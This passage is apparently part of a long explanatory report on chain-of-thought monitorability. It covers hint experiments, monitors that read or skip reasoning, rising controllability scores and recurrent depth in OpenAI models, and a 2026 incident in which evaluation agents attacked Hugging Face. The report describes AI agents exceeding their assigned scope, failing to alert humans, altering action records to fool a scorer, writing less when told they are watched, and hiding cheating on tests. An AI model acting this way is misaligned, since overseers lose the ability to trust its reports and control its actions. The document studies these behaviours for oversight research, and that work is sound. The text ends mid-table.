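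These results show that written reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention something else that did, but they don't show that the reasoning is truthful. In the apple example, the model might answer "sinks" because it has just written that apples are denser than water. Removing that sentence would then change the answer, so the text would pass the test with the dots, even though the sentence is false and the model may have written it because of the professor.

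The tests can also overstate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. Some chains of thought state the answer before the model formally gives it, so removing one can change the answer even if the model didn't use the reasons in it. The forgetting test works only when a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and a chain of thought with one influential step and several irrelevant ones still passes.

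A stricter test is whether an observer could reproduce the model's answer from the text. This comes closest to what an overseer needs for prediction. But the apple text would pass this test too, because anyone who believed it would say that the apple sinks. The observer would need to know about the professor only when predicting what the model will do if the professor gives different advice.

### Asking the same question many times

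If a model leaves out a hint only because it has to be selective, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts at the question. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated 128 attempts per question. They used the pass@k formula to calculate the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint, counting only attempts that switched to the suggested answer.

Gemma reached nearly 90 percent with 16 attempts when the hint was the professor's opinion, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts made little difference to any of the three models when the hint was the metadata or the black squares. Qwen3-32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, improved with extra attempts for all three kinds of hint, but most for the professor's opinion.

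A result of nearly 90 percent is less reassuring than it sounds. A model that mentions the hint in only 13 percent of its attempts would do about as well, if the attempts are independent:

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

An overseer who has to approve a single action usually has only the reasoning that led to it, and would miss the hint 87 percent of the time. Repeated attempts are more useful to an auditor who has time to run a model many times and wants to learn what generally influences its decisions. But the auditor won't have planted the influence, and still has to notice the one text that mentions it.

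Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that they are only picking out the occasional honest attempt. They reply that if honesty were random, mentions would increase similarly for every kind of hint as the number of attempts grows. But the increase depends heavily on how often a single attempt mentions the hint. At a rate of 0.2 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is about 3 percent, so the curve would look nearly flat. Differences in this rate alone could therefore produce the different curves.

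Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models may see a person's advice as worth acknowledging, but not metadata or black squares. If so, a model mentioning the professor's advice is weak evidence that it would mention an answer key it found in a file, and an overseer would care more about the answer key.

### How a hint can act through text that never names it

Some critics of chain of thought think that models settle on an answer first and write the reasoning afterwards to justify it. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. They compared a model's probability of giving the suggested answer, p, in three situations:

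direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(plain question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted reasoning) − p(plain question, original reasoning)

The "hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote when the question included the hint. Suppose the model gives the suggested answer a 10 percent chance when the prompt contains the plain question and its original reasoning. If adding the hint to the question raises this to 30 percent, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If the researchers instead leave out the hint and substitute the hinted reasoning, and the chance rises to 45 percent, the indirect effect is 35 points. The indirect effect must come through the reasoning text because the question doesn't include the hint.

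When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the texts did not mention the professor. Hints in the metadata mostly influenced the answer without going through the text, while hints given as black squares mostly influenced it through the text. This is consistent with the metadata giving the answer away and the less obvious squares leaving the model more to work out.

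So the reasoning at least sometimes affects the answer rather than only justifying it. But as with the three dots, a text that states its conclusion will push the model towards that conclusion, however good or bad the reasons before it are. The calculation gives the effect of the whole text and doesn't separate the arguments from the stated answer.

Qwen3-32B behaved differently. When the hint was in the metadata, the model's text made the suggested answer less likely, yet the model still switched to that answer. The text alone can't explain the switch, and a reader who relied on it would have expected a different answer.

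Zaman and Srivastava also examined the models with the logit lens, which converts a network's internal activity at each layer into the words it would produce if the calculation stopped there. Even when the written reasoning never mentioned the professor, words such as "Stanford" and "professor" sometimes appeared among the top five candidates. This tended to happen near the word "answer", after words such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The researchers knew to search for these words because they had planted them. The results show that the hint was still active while the model wrote about other things, but not that this activity changed the answer.

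Written reasoning that carries a hidden influence into the answer is better for an overseer than reasoning unrelated to the answer, because it contains claims to check. Anyone can reject the claim that apples are denser than water. But when a model works beyond its readers' knowledge, they may be unable to spot the false claim, and a mention of the professor might be the only warning they could understand.

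Interpretability tools may help when overseers already suspect a particular influence. Zaman and Srivastava give the example of race and gender. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that represent such attributes and have changed those patterns to reduce bias. They can do this even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention the attributes. An influence that nobody has thought of is harder to find this way.

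### Monitors with and without the reasoning

Monitorability experiments test whether reading an AI agent's reasoning helps a monitor catch violations, without trying to determine what caused each action. Researchers let the agent work on tasks and establish which records contain a violation. They then give the monitor either the actions alone or the actions together with the reasoning, and compare how many violations it catches. This directly measures how useful the reasoning is to an overseer in practice, but only for that agent, monitor and set of tasks.

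Reading models' reasoning has already exposed several kinds of misbehaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, lists models that made up facts on purpose, collected rewards without doing the task properly, or only pretended to accept the goals of their training. These cases show that the reasoning can reveal misbehaviour, but not how often it does, because nobody can list the violations that every monitor missed. Exame also describes tests presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which monitors that read the reasoning found problems they had missed when they saw only the actions.

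UK AISI got the opposite result in a security simulation. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the monitor was its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. When the monitor received only the record of actions, it missed 19 percent of the records that contained a violation. When it also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51 percent.

If both figures come from the same records, then for every 100 violations, the reasoning led the monitor to miss at least 32 that it had flagged from the actions alone. The true number could be higher, because the reasoning may also have helped the monitor catch some violations it had missed before.

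Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. An explanation that makes a violation look reasonable could cause this failure. UK AISI points to a different risk, that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and the institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Repeating the test with monitors from other developers would show whether using a monitor from the same family affects the results.

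According to Exame, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) doesn't give the number of records in the comparison or explain why the monitor did worse. Without the number of records, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how precise the two percentages are. The simulation also involved no real systems. Still, the difference is large enough that overseers shouldn't assume more text always helps.

Overseers can still make use of the reasoning. They could run one monitor that sees only the actions and another that also sees the reasoning, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. On the same records, this arrangement would miss at most 19 percent of violations, because it misses only those that both monitors miss. It would also raise more false alarms, and people can keep up only if there aren't too many. A monitor can't be judged by its rate of missed violations alone, because one that flags every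 record misses nothing.

### Readable text and training for better text

Neither the hint experiment nor a comparison of monitors establishes whether people can read the reasoning. A language model could judge or monitor reasoning that switches between English and Chinese, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, but a person who knows only one of the languages couldn't follow it. An AI monitor could therefore score well on reasoning that its human overseers can't understand, and they would have to trust the monitor's account of it.

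The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to agree on standard tests of the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of a model's chain of thought. It suggests that a developer might then reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Separate scores for the three qualities would be more useful for this decision than a single total. R1's readable but incomplete texts could get the same total as an accurate record in private shorthand, and an overseer would need to deal with the two differently.

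Developers could also train models to do better on such tests, but a better score may then be weaker evidence that a model's written reasoning shows what produced its answer. Researchers have trained models to admit when they exploit flaws in how their work is rewarded. Zaman and Srivastava say it is unclear how far this honesty extends, because the test cases closely resembled the training cases. A model might learn to mention professors and metadata but still leave out influences it wasn't trained to report.

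Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make the reasoning look better than the behaviour behind it. The Frontier Model Forum cites 2025 OpenAI research on this risk and advises developers, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also stops short of recommending that companies publish their models' internal reasoning, since public attention might push them to tidy it up. But outsiders who can't see the reasoning can't check a company's claims about how faithful it is.

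### When models suspect a test

All these experiments assume that models reason in tests much as they do in real work. In November 2026 OpenAI examined how often six of its models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. According to Exame, the models did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of a sample of real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

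OpenAI could measure this only because the models wrote their suspicions in their chain of thought. But the true rates could be higher in both settings. If models often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer, as in the hint experiments, they may also fail to mention a suspicion that changed their behaviour. A written suspicion also doesn't prove that the model acted differently because of it. To find out, researchers would have to change the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested.

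## Changes in readable reasoning from one model generation to the next

Most experiments on written reasoning cover one model, or a few from the same year, so they can't show whether overseers become less able to oversee models as the models improve. Researchers have to repeat a test on successive generations to find that out. Much of the published evidence of this kind comes from OpenAI. On one test, its models went from almost never controlling the form of their reasoning to doing so most of the time within a few releases.

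### Two indirect measures

Researchers cannot count the misbehaviour that every monitor missed, so they track two abilities that would help a model keep misbehaviour out of its chain of thought.

Researchers test how well a model can solve tasks without writing out its reasoning by having it answer immediately and counting the correct answers. Some convert the result into a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can manage this way, measured by how long the task takes a human. A model with a longer horizon gets more done between one token and the next, so it has to write down less.

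The other is controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning. For example, researchers might ask it to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A model that can do this could in principle steal a password without using the word "password" in its chain of thought.

A model that can plan a theft without writing out its reasoning may leave no text, while a model with good control over its written reasoning can write several pages that never mention the theft. But neither score shows that a model hides anything unasked, since a model could do well on both tests and still write out everything it does in ordinary work.

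### Low scores in March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at several universities published CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks for measuring controllability. Each task combines a problem from an existing test with one instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that all 13 models tested usually failed to comply.

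The models often noticed that they were failing. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the term "XOR", used it several times, remarked on the slip, and then used it four more times. When the instructions applied to their final answers, the same models complied in 37.8 to 69.3 percent of cases. They could evidently understand such instructions but had trouble following them in their reasoning.

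Published accounts give different ranges for the scores. OpenAI gives 0.1 to 15.4 percent for the "current" frontier models it tested. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives the same range for all 13 models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but The Decoder reports 36.1 percent for that model and less than 10 percent for most of the others. Most likely, OpenAI didn't count Claude 3.7 Sonnet as current, since the test also included two newer Claude models, and Business Standard left out the word "current". If so, the full range is 0.1 to 36.1 percent.

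If so, one of the oldest models in the test had the most control, and controllability doesn't simply rise with each generation. DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest. In Anthropic's earlier experiment with hints, R1 had mentioned its use of the hints more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, as one would expect if control makes omissions easier. But two models are too few to establish a pattern.

OpenAI also found that larger open models scored somewhat higher than smaller ones, and that all models scored lower when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score by up to four percentage points, according to The Decoder. An automatic search for more effective prompts raised scores on the kinds of instruction used in the search, but hardly at all on new kinds.

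OpenAI called the low scores good news but admitted it didn't know why they were low or whether they would stay low. It proposed the test as an early warning and promised to publish a score for each new frontier model, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### GPT-6 Astra

The scores rose sharply within six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* in Financial Express gives the model's score and those of two earlier models. The table also includes the figures The Decoder reported for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

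| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |

The last three figures are the ones to compare because they apply to reasoning of the same length. At about four characters per token, 10,000 characters of English are roughly 2,500 tokens. Some of the rise from 0.3 to 1.7 percent may come from the shorter texts, since models have less control over their reasoning as it gets longer. OpenAI didn't tie its March range to a single length either, so 60.9 percent and 15.4 percent aren't directly comparable.

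The test may also have changed. OpenAI puts its size in March at over 13,000 tasks and The Decoder at over 14,000. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* notes that some models are better at leaving information out and others at adding it, so the mix of instructions affects the scores. A different mix could shift them by a few points, but it would have to be very different to account for a rise from 1.7 to 60.9 percent.

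Direct tests of monitoring also show a decline. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's system card, which puts Astra's monitorability well below GPT-5.6 Sol's for most output lengths. Astra's shorter reasoning can't fully explain the gap, because monitors also did worse on outputs of similar length. OpenAI also says in its safety overview that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

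When researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. According to Financial Express, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only commands to software tools and no reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings. A monitor can judge such attacks only by their commands.

Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports OpenAI's statement that Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. The argument from limited serial depth predicts this, since harder problems need more written steps. Astra's reasoning text also remained revealing in some simulated cyberattacks run by UK AISI, where the model often acknowledged that a target was outside its assignment and then attacked it anyway.

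OpenAI justified releasing Astra on the grounds that it generally behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious misbehaviour warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the monitors rely partly on written reasoning, a model that reveals less misbehaviour in its reasoning will set off fewer warnings even if it behaves no better. The lower count is good evidence of better behaviour only to the extent that the warnings were based on Astra's actions.

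OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves software tools, and began investigating monitors that read internal activity. Gizmodo reports that the company also promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but didn't define the limit. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, but he thinks that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

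### Recurrent depth

Astra is also unusually good at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20 percent of the tasks, its odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) would be 0.25. Astra's odds would then be 2.15, which corresponds to solving about 68 percent.

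One possible cause is recurrent depth, in which a network sends its activity through some of its layers more than once before it writes each token. Take a network with four layers. Normally the activity passes through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model then writes a token. With recurrent depth, the order might be:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The activity now passes through eight layers of calculation, so the depth is eight, but the developer stores the weights of only four layers. The intermediate steps are all lists of numbers, and an overseer sees no more text than before. Developers are drawn to this design because it is cheaper. Understanding AI explains that a network with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory.

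The model still has to write a token after a fixed number of loops. A model that feeds its activations directly back into the bottom layer could keep looping without writing one, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* warns that nobody can yet read the numbers such a model would reason in.

Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had used recurrent depth for part of Astra's network. Safety experts told the magazine that this could make people lose the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning sooner. Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's flagship model in 2023. By the calculation with S and D, doubling the depth would reduce the number of times a model must write something down by about half at most.

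Doubling a model's depth may still matter, because ability can grow faster than depth. In the rotation experiment by He and colleagues, doubling the layers nearly quadrupled how much small transformers could track without writing anything down. There is no reason to expect the same ratio in law or programming.

Critics, including some former OpenAI researchers, are more worried about later models. According to Understanding AI, they argue that developers who find that a little looping makes models better and cheaper will be tempted to do more of it. In the four-layer example, each extra trip through layers 2 and 3 adds two steps, so ten trips would give a depth of 22 with the same four sets of weights. Each trip takes computing time, which limits how many a developer would want, but this limit is much looser than the one set by the cost of adding new layers. Pachocki's figure describes OpenAI's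 models in September 2026 and places no limit on later ones.

It is also unclear how much looping contributed to Astra's drop in monitorability. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the drop to models becoming more intelligent and not to changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo. Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, also questions whether looping is related to hidden reasoning. According to Understanding AI, both greater intelligence and looping may have contributed. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in looping and compare how much each one writes.

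### Four causes in OpenAI's November study

On 10 November OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Its authors include Pachocki and Korbak, who had left OpenAI by then. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect the two indirect measures.

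For pretraining, they used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

A better model has a lower perplexity. Suppose a model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The values of −log₂ p are 1 and 3, which average 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

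OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. One likely reason is that human text often gives a result without the working. To predict what follows "17 times 24 is", a model has to do the multiplication before it writes the next token. Learning from human text therefore makes models more legible by giving them a human vocabulary for their reasoning, but it also makes them less legible by training them to reason without words where human writers skipped the steps.

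*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, presents further evidence that lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of text, is strongly correlated with less monitorable reasoning. The correlation doesn't prove that better prediction is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to differ in size and design. Overseers can still use perplexity as a warning, because developers can measure it before the later stages of training begin.

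Perplexity may also help explain why the problem became prominent in 2026. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most progress in those years came from later training, especially teaching models to reason in writing. Perplexity has been falling again since GPT-5.3. If the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning is causal, overseers benefited from a period, now over, in which models improved mainly by writing more. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of unseen text.

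OpenAI found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover gives Astra's reported looping as an example. This is consistent with Korbak's remark in September, because a design can improve unwritten reasoning in general and still account for little of the difference between two particular models.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data (training material written by earlier AI systems) affect the other measure, because both can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. One possible explanation is that a model trained on other models' reasoning learns to treat a chain of thought as a document with a style it can adopt or change. Whatever the mechanism, the finding weakens the second ground of the objection, because a model that learns more from other models has less of a human starting point.

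OpenAI concludes from the four results together that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though it calls both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at evading monitors. A model can keep its reasoning in lowercase by following a simple rule, but to evade a monitor it has to recognise which of its thoughts would look suspicious, leave them out, and still finish a task that may depend on them. A high controllability score is therefore a reason to test monitoring directly, but it can't replace those tests. OpenAI ran both kinds of test on Astra, and the results worsened on both.

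### Reinforcement learning in March and in November

In March, OpenAI reported that the controllability of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In November, it reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, which seems to contradict the March finding.

Both results can be right, because the effect probably depends on what the training rewards. OLMo's training rewarded it for solving mathematical problems but not for following instructions about its reasoning, so it could lose that skill while adopting whatever style produced correct answers. This kind of training also often lengthens reasoning, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and longer reasoning is harder to control.

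Commercial models go through reinforcement learning on a much wider range of tasks. Developers may reward them for following detailed instructions or for using fewer tokens, and either could teach a model to control its own reasoning. The CoT-Control paper reports that GPT-5.1 had more of this control than GPT-5. It passes on, but does not test, the suggestion that GPT-5.1 learned to adjust how long it thinks to the difficulty of the problem, and that this skill might carry over to other kinds of control. The fall in OLMo's score is therefore weak evidence of what a large developer's training will do.

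A model can also gain more control over its reasoning without that reasoning becoming less monitorable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents better monitorability as a by-product of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Such training could in principle make reasoning more informative in ordinary use and give the model the ability to disguise it. Overseers would then see monitorability improve steadily until a model had a reason to disguise its reasoning.

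The most direct danger to readable reasoning is a reward that depends on the text of the reasoning. OpenAI has a policy against training frontier models this way, but found that it had accidentally done so in some cases. It published evidence that the mistake hadn't damaged monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Limited exposure to such a reward evidently doesn't always ruin monitorability, though the review doesn't show how much exposure would.

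### Training reasoning to be informative again

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. Earlier researchers had rewarded models when a monitor judged them correctly, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The new method uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

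The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an answer. The training procedure then calculates how probable each answer would be after each of the chains:

reward = log p(answer after its own chain) − log(average p(answer after each chain))

The procedure also divides the result by the answer's length. Suppose there are two chains, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward before this division is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68. If both chains are so vague that the answer has a probability of 0.5 after either, the reward is zero. The training concentrates on the least informative chains.

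A model could cheat by turning ordinary phrases into a private code for its answers. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model for changing which answers follow from a given chain of thought. They don't claim this rules out deception, and no training objective could guarantee that a model won't learn to conceal its reasoning selectively.

They tested the method on models whose reasoning they had first made worse. For example, they trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter reasoning. Another language model rated how complete and understandable that reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The extra training recovered 56 percent of this loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in tokens. On two other sets of questions, which the model hadn't been trained on, it recovered 42 and 24 percent.

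The harder case was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. Its programs passed the tests it could see but usually failed hidden ones, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught only 1.4 percent of the cheating. After the extra training, the monitor caught 37.4 percent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent of honest attempts. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught 54.5 percent but raised false alarms on about a fifth of honest attempts.

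The model also cheated much less, in 26.6 percent of attempts instead of 86.3 percent. Out of 100 attempts, the number of undetected cheats therefore fell from about 85 to about 17:

86.3 × (1 − 0.014) ≈ 85

26.6 × (1 − 0.374) ≈ 17

Most of the improvement came from the change in behaviour. Anwar and colleagues had foreseen that training could work in two ways, by making a model reveal what it already does or by changing its behaviour to something easier to explain. An overseer should welcome either, but only the first shows that a developer can make a misbehaving model reveal its misbehaviour. Even after training, the monitor missed more than 60 percent of the remaining cheating.

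In a December summary of the same research, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report gains for models whose reasoning had not been damaged. Monitors reading the chain of thought and probes reading internal activity both became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the reasoning had more influence on the final answer.

The method rewards reasoning that predicts the answer, whether or not it reveals what caused the answer. For example, the claim that apples are denser than water would earn a high reward because it predicts the answer "sinks", even if the model never mentioned the professor.

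The training also does not restore the need to write out reasoning. A developer could train Astra to write out steps it can do silently, but this would only be what Korbak and colleagues call a tendency, which Astra might drop in unfamiliar situations. The experiments used models far less capable than Astra, so nobody knows yet how well the method works on the systems where it is most needed.

### A smaller model that thinks for longer

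Developers could also preserve written reasoning by choosing a different model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Inc. Russia describes the trade-off that follows from OpenAI's earlier research. A fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor but uses more computation.

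A company that answers millions of requests pays for the additional tokens every time, and its customers wait longer. The benefit appears only in the rare cases when a monitor catches something it would otherwise have missed. Competition therefore pushes developers towards short reasoning. Recurrent depth appeals to them because it offers more ability with less memory and less text.

Even a company willing to pay for a smaller model to reason at greater length may not always be able to use one. Some of the tasks for which overseers most want readable reasoning may be ones that only the most powerful models can do, however long a smaller model reasons. For routine work that several models can do well enough, choosing the one that writes out more of its reasoning is a simple precaution.

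### What other developers disclose

It is difficult to tell whether the decline is specific to OpenAI, because other companies publish less comparable information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper on the ICML conference website, proposes that every developer report whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much detection improves when the monitor can read the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four.

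The March study included models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen, but all of them were at least several months old by then. Newer results are scattered. Claude Fable 5.1 came second to Astra in the independent test of unwritten reasoning, and Anthropic has published perplexity figures for its models. In December draganover called on all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to the time horizon their models reach without writing out their reasoning, as OpenAI did in November. If the relationship holds across companies, other developers' models are probably moving in the same direction as OpenAI's, even without looping.

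The ICML paper also recommends that developers give outsiders access to chains of thought. OpenAI's disclosures about Astra have drawn more criticism than silence would have, which gives its competitors a reason not to do the same. An agreement among developers to disclose the same kinds of information would reduce that disadvantage.

### The dismissed researchers

The issue has also divided OpenAI's staff. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Understanding AI reports that they heard different reasons. Korbak and Balesni said OpenAI objected to their dealings with outside safety organisations, which they described as part of their work. Wang said the reason was access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had granted for recruiting and had not removed when asked.

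In an open letter, the three wrote that leading models were becoming harder to monitor. They argued that companies relying on monitoring for safety should not go ahead with developments that make it harder still. Korbak believed that raising this concern had led to the dismissal. OpenAI replied that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust, that the decisions had nothing to do with speaking out about safety, and that it encourages internal debate. The public evidence doesn't establish which account is right.

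The two sides had agreed on much of the science. Pachocki and all three researchers signed the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which recommends that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. Pachocki said in September that he too was worried about losing monitorability, but that OpenAI had not moved far toward losing it. The letter calls for a halt to changes that reduce monitorability further, whereas OpenAI has said only that it will stop at a limit it has not yet defined.

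## What records of real incidents let investigators see

In the experiments on written reasoning, researchers planted a hint or set a task, so they knew what to look for. After a real incident, investigators start from the damage and use the records to work out what the models did and why. Several incidents in 2026 left long records of AI agents' reasoning and actions, and people later learned far more from them than they had noticed at the time.

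### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string from a target program. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

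Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought.

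The agents' reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked. An investigator who saw only their actions might have concluded that they were stealing answers. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They soon worked out the correct flags by another route, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

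Agents also acknowledged in the transcripts that they were exceeding their assignment. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

### What the transcripts left uncertain

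Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only spot-check. They caught it making mistakes and being too charitable. In one summary, it didn't make clear that an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as something harmless. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed one.

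The agents' messages were also hard for people to read because they were strings of abbreviations and task names. Other agents often seemed to understand them at once, even when the messages appeared to contain too little context. METR suggests that copies of the same model, working on similar tasks, may share context that a human reader lacks. Text made up largely of English words can therefore be more legible to other AI agents than to an overseer.

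Some gaps in the investigation were unrelated to how readable the records were. METR does not know why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. It also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for earlier examples.

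Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions interpretability or the model's internal activity. Henry concludes that nobody read the model's internals, though it may have been possible to do so. But he also cites Google DeepMind's warning that most existing techniques struggle with agents and long chains of thought, so it is unclear how much investigators would have learned from reading them.

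### Altered transcripts

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which an agent had made the record of an action differ from what it did. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool an imagined scorer, and METR saw little sign that they were trying to fool people. The agents showed no interest in altering their chains of thought.

A few false entries barely change the account of the attack, but they show that the agents could tamper with the evidence about themselves. Clumsy alterations are easier to find than skilful ones, so 7 percent is a minimum. METR doubts that it missed large-scale tampering, because if it had, it would expect to have also found some moderately skilful attempts. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents' skill would have grown gradually and visibly.

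OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. METR, however, found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different copy of the log, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. The difference matters for monitor design because some monitors rely on an accurate record of the agent's actions, the part of the transcript that agents in the incident had learned to alter. In UK AISI's simulation, a monitor caught more violations when it saw only the agent's actions than when it also saw the reasoning, but that advantage depends on the record being accurate.

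### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. The company's technical report gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access |
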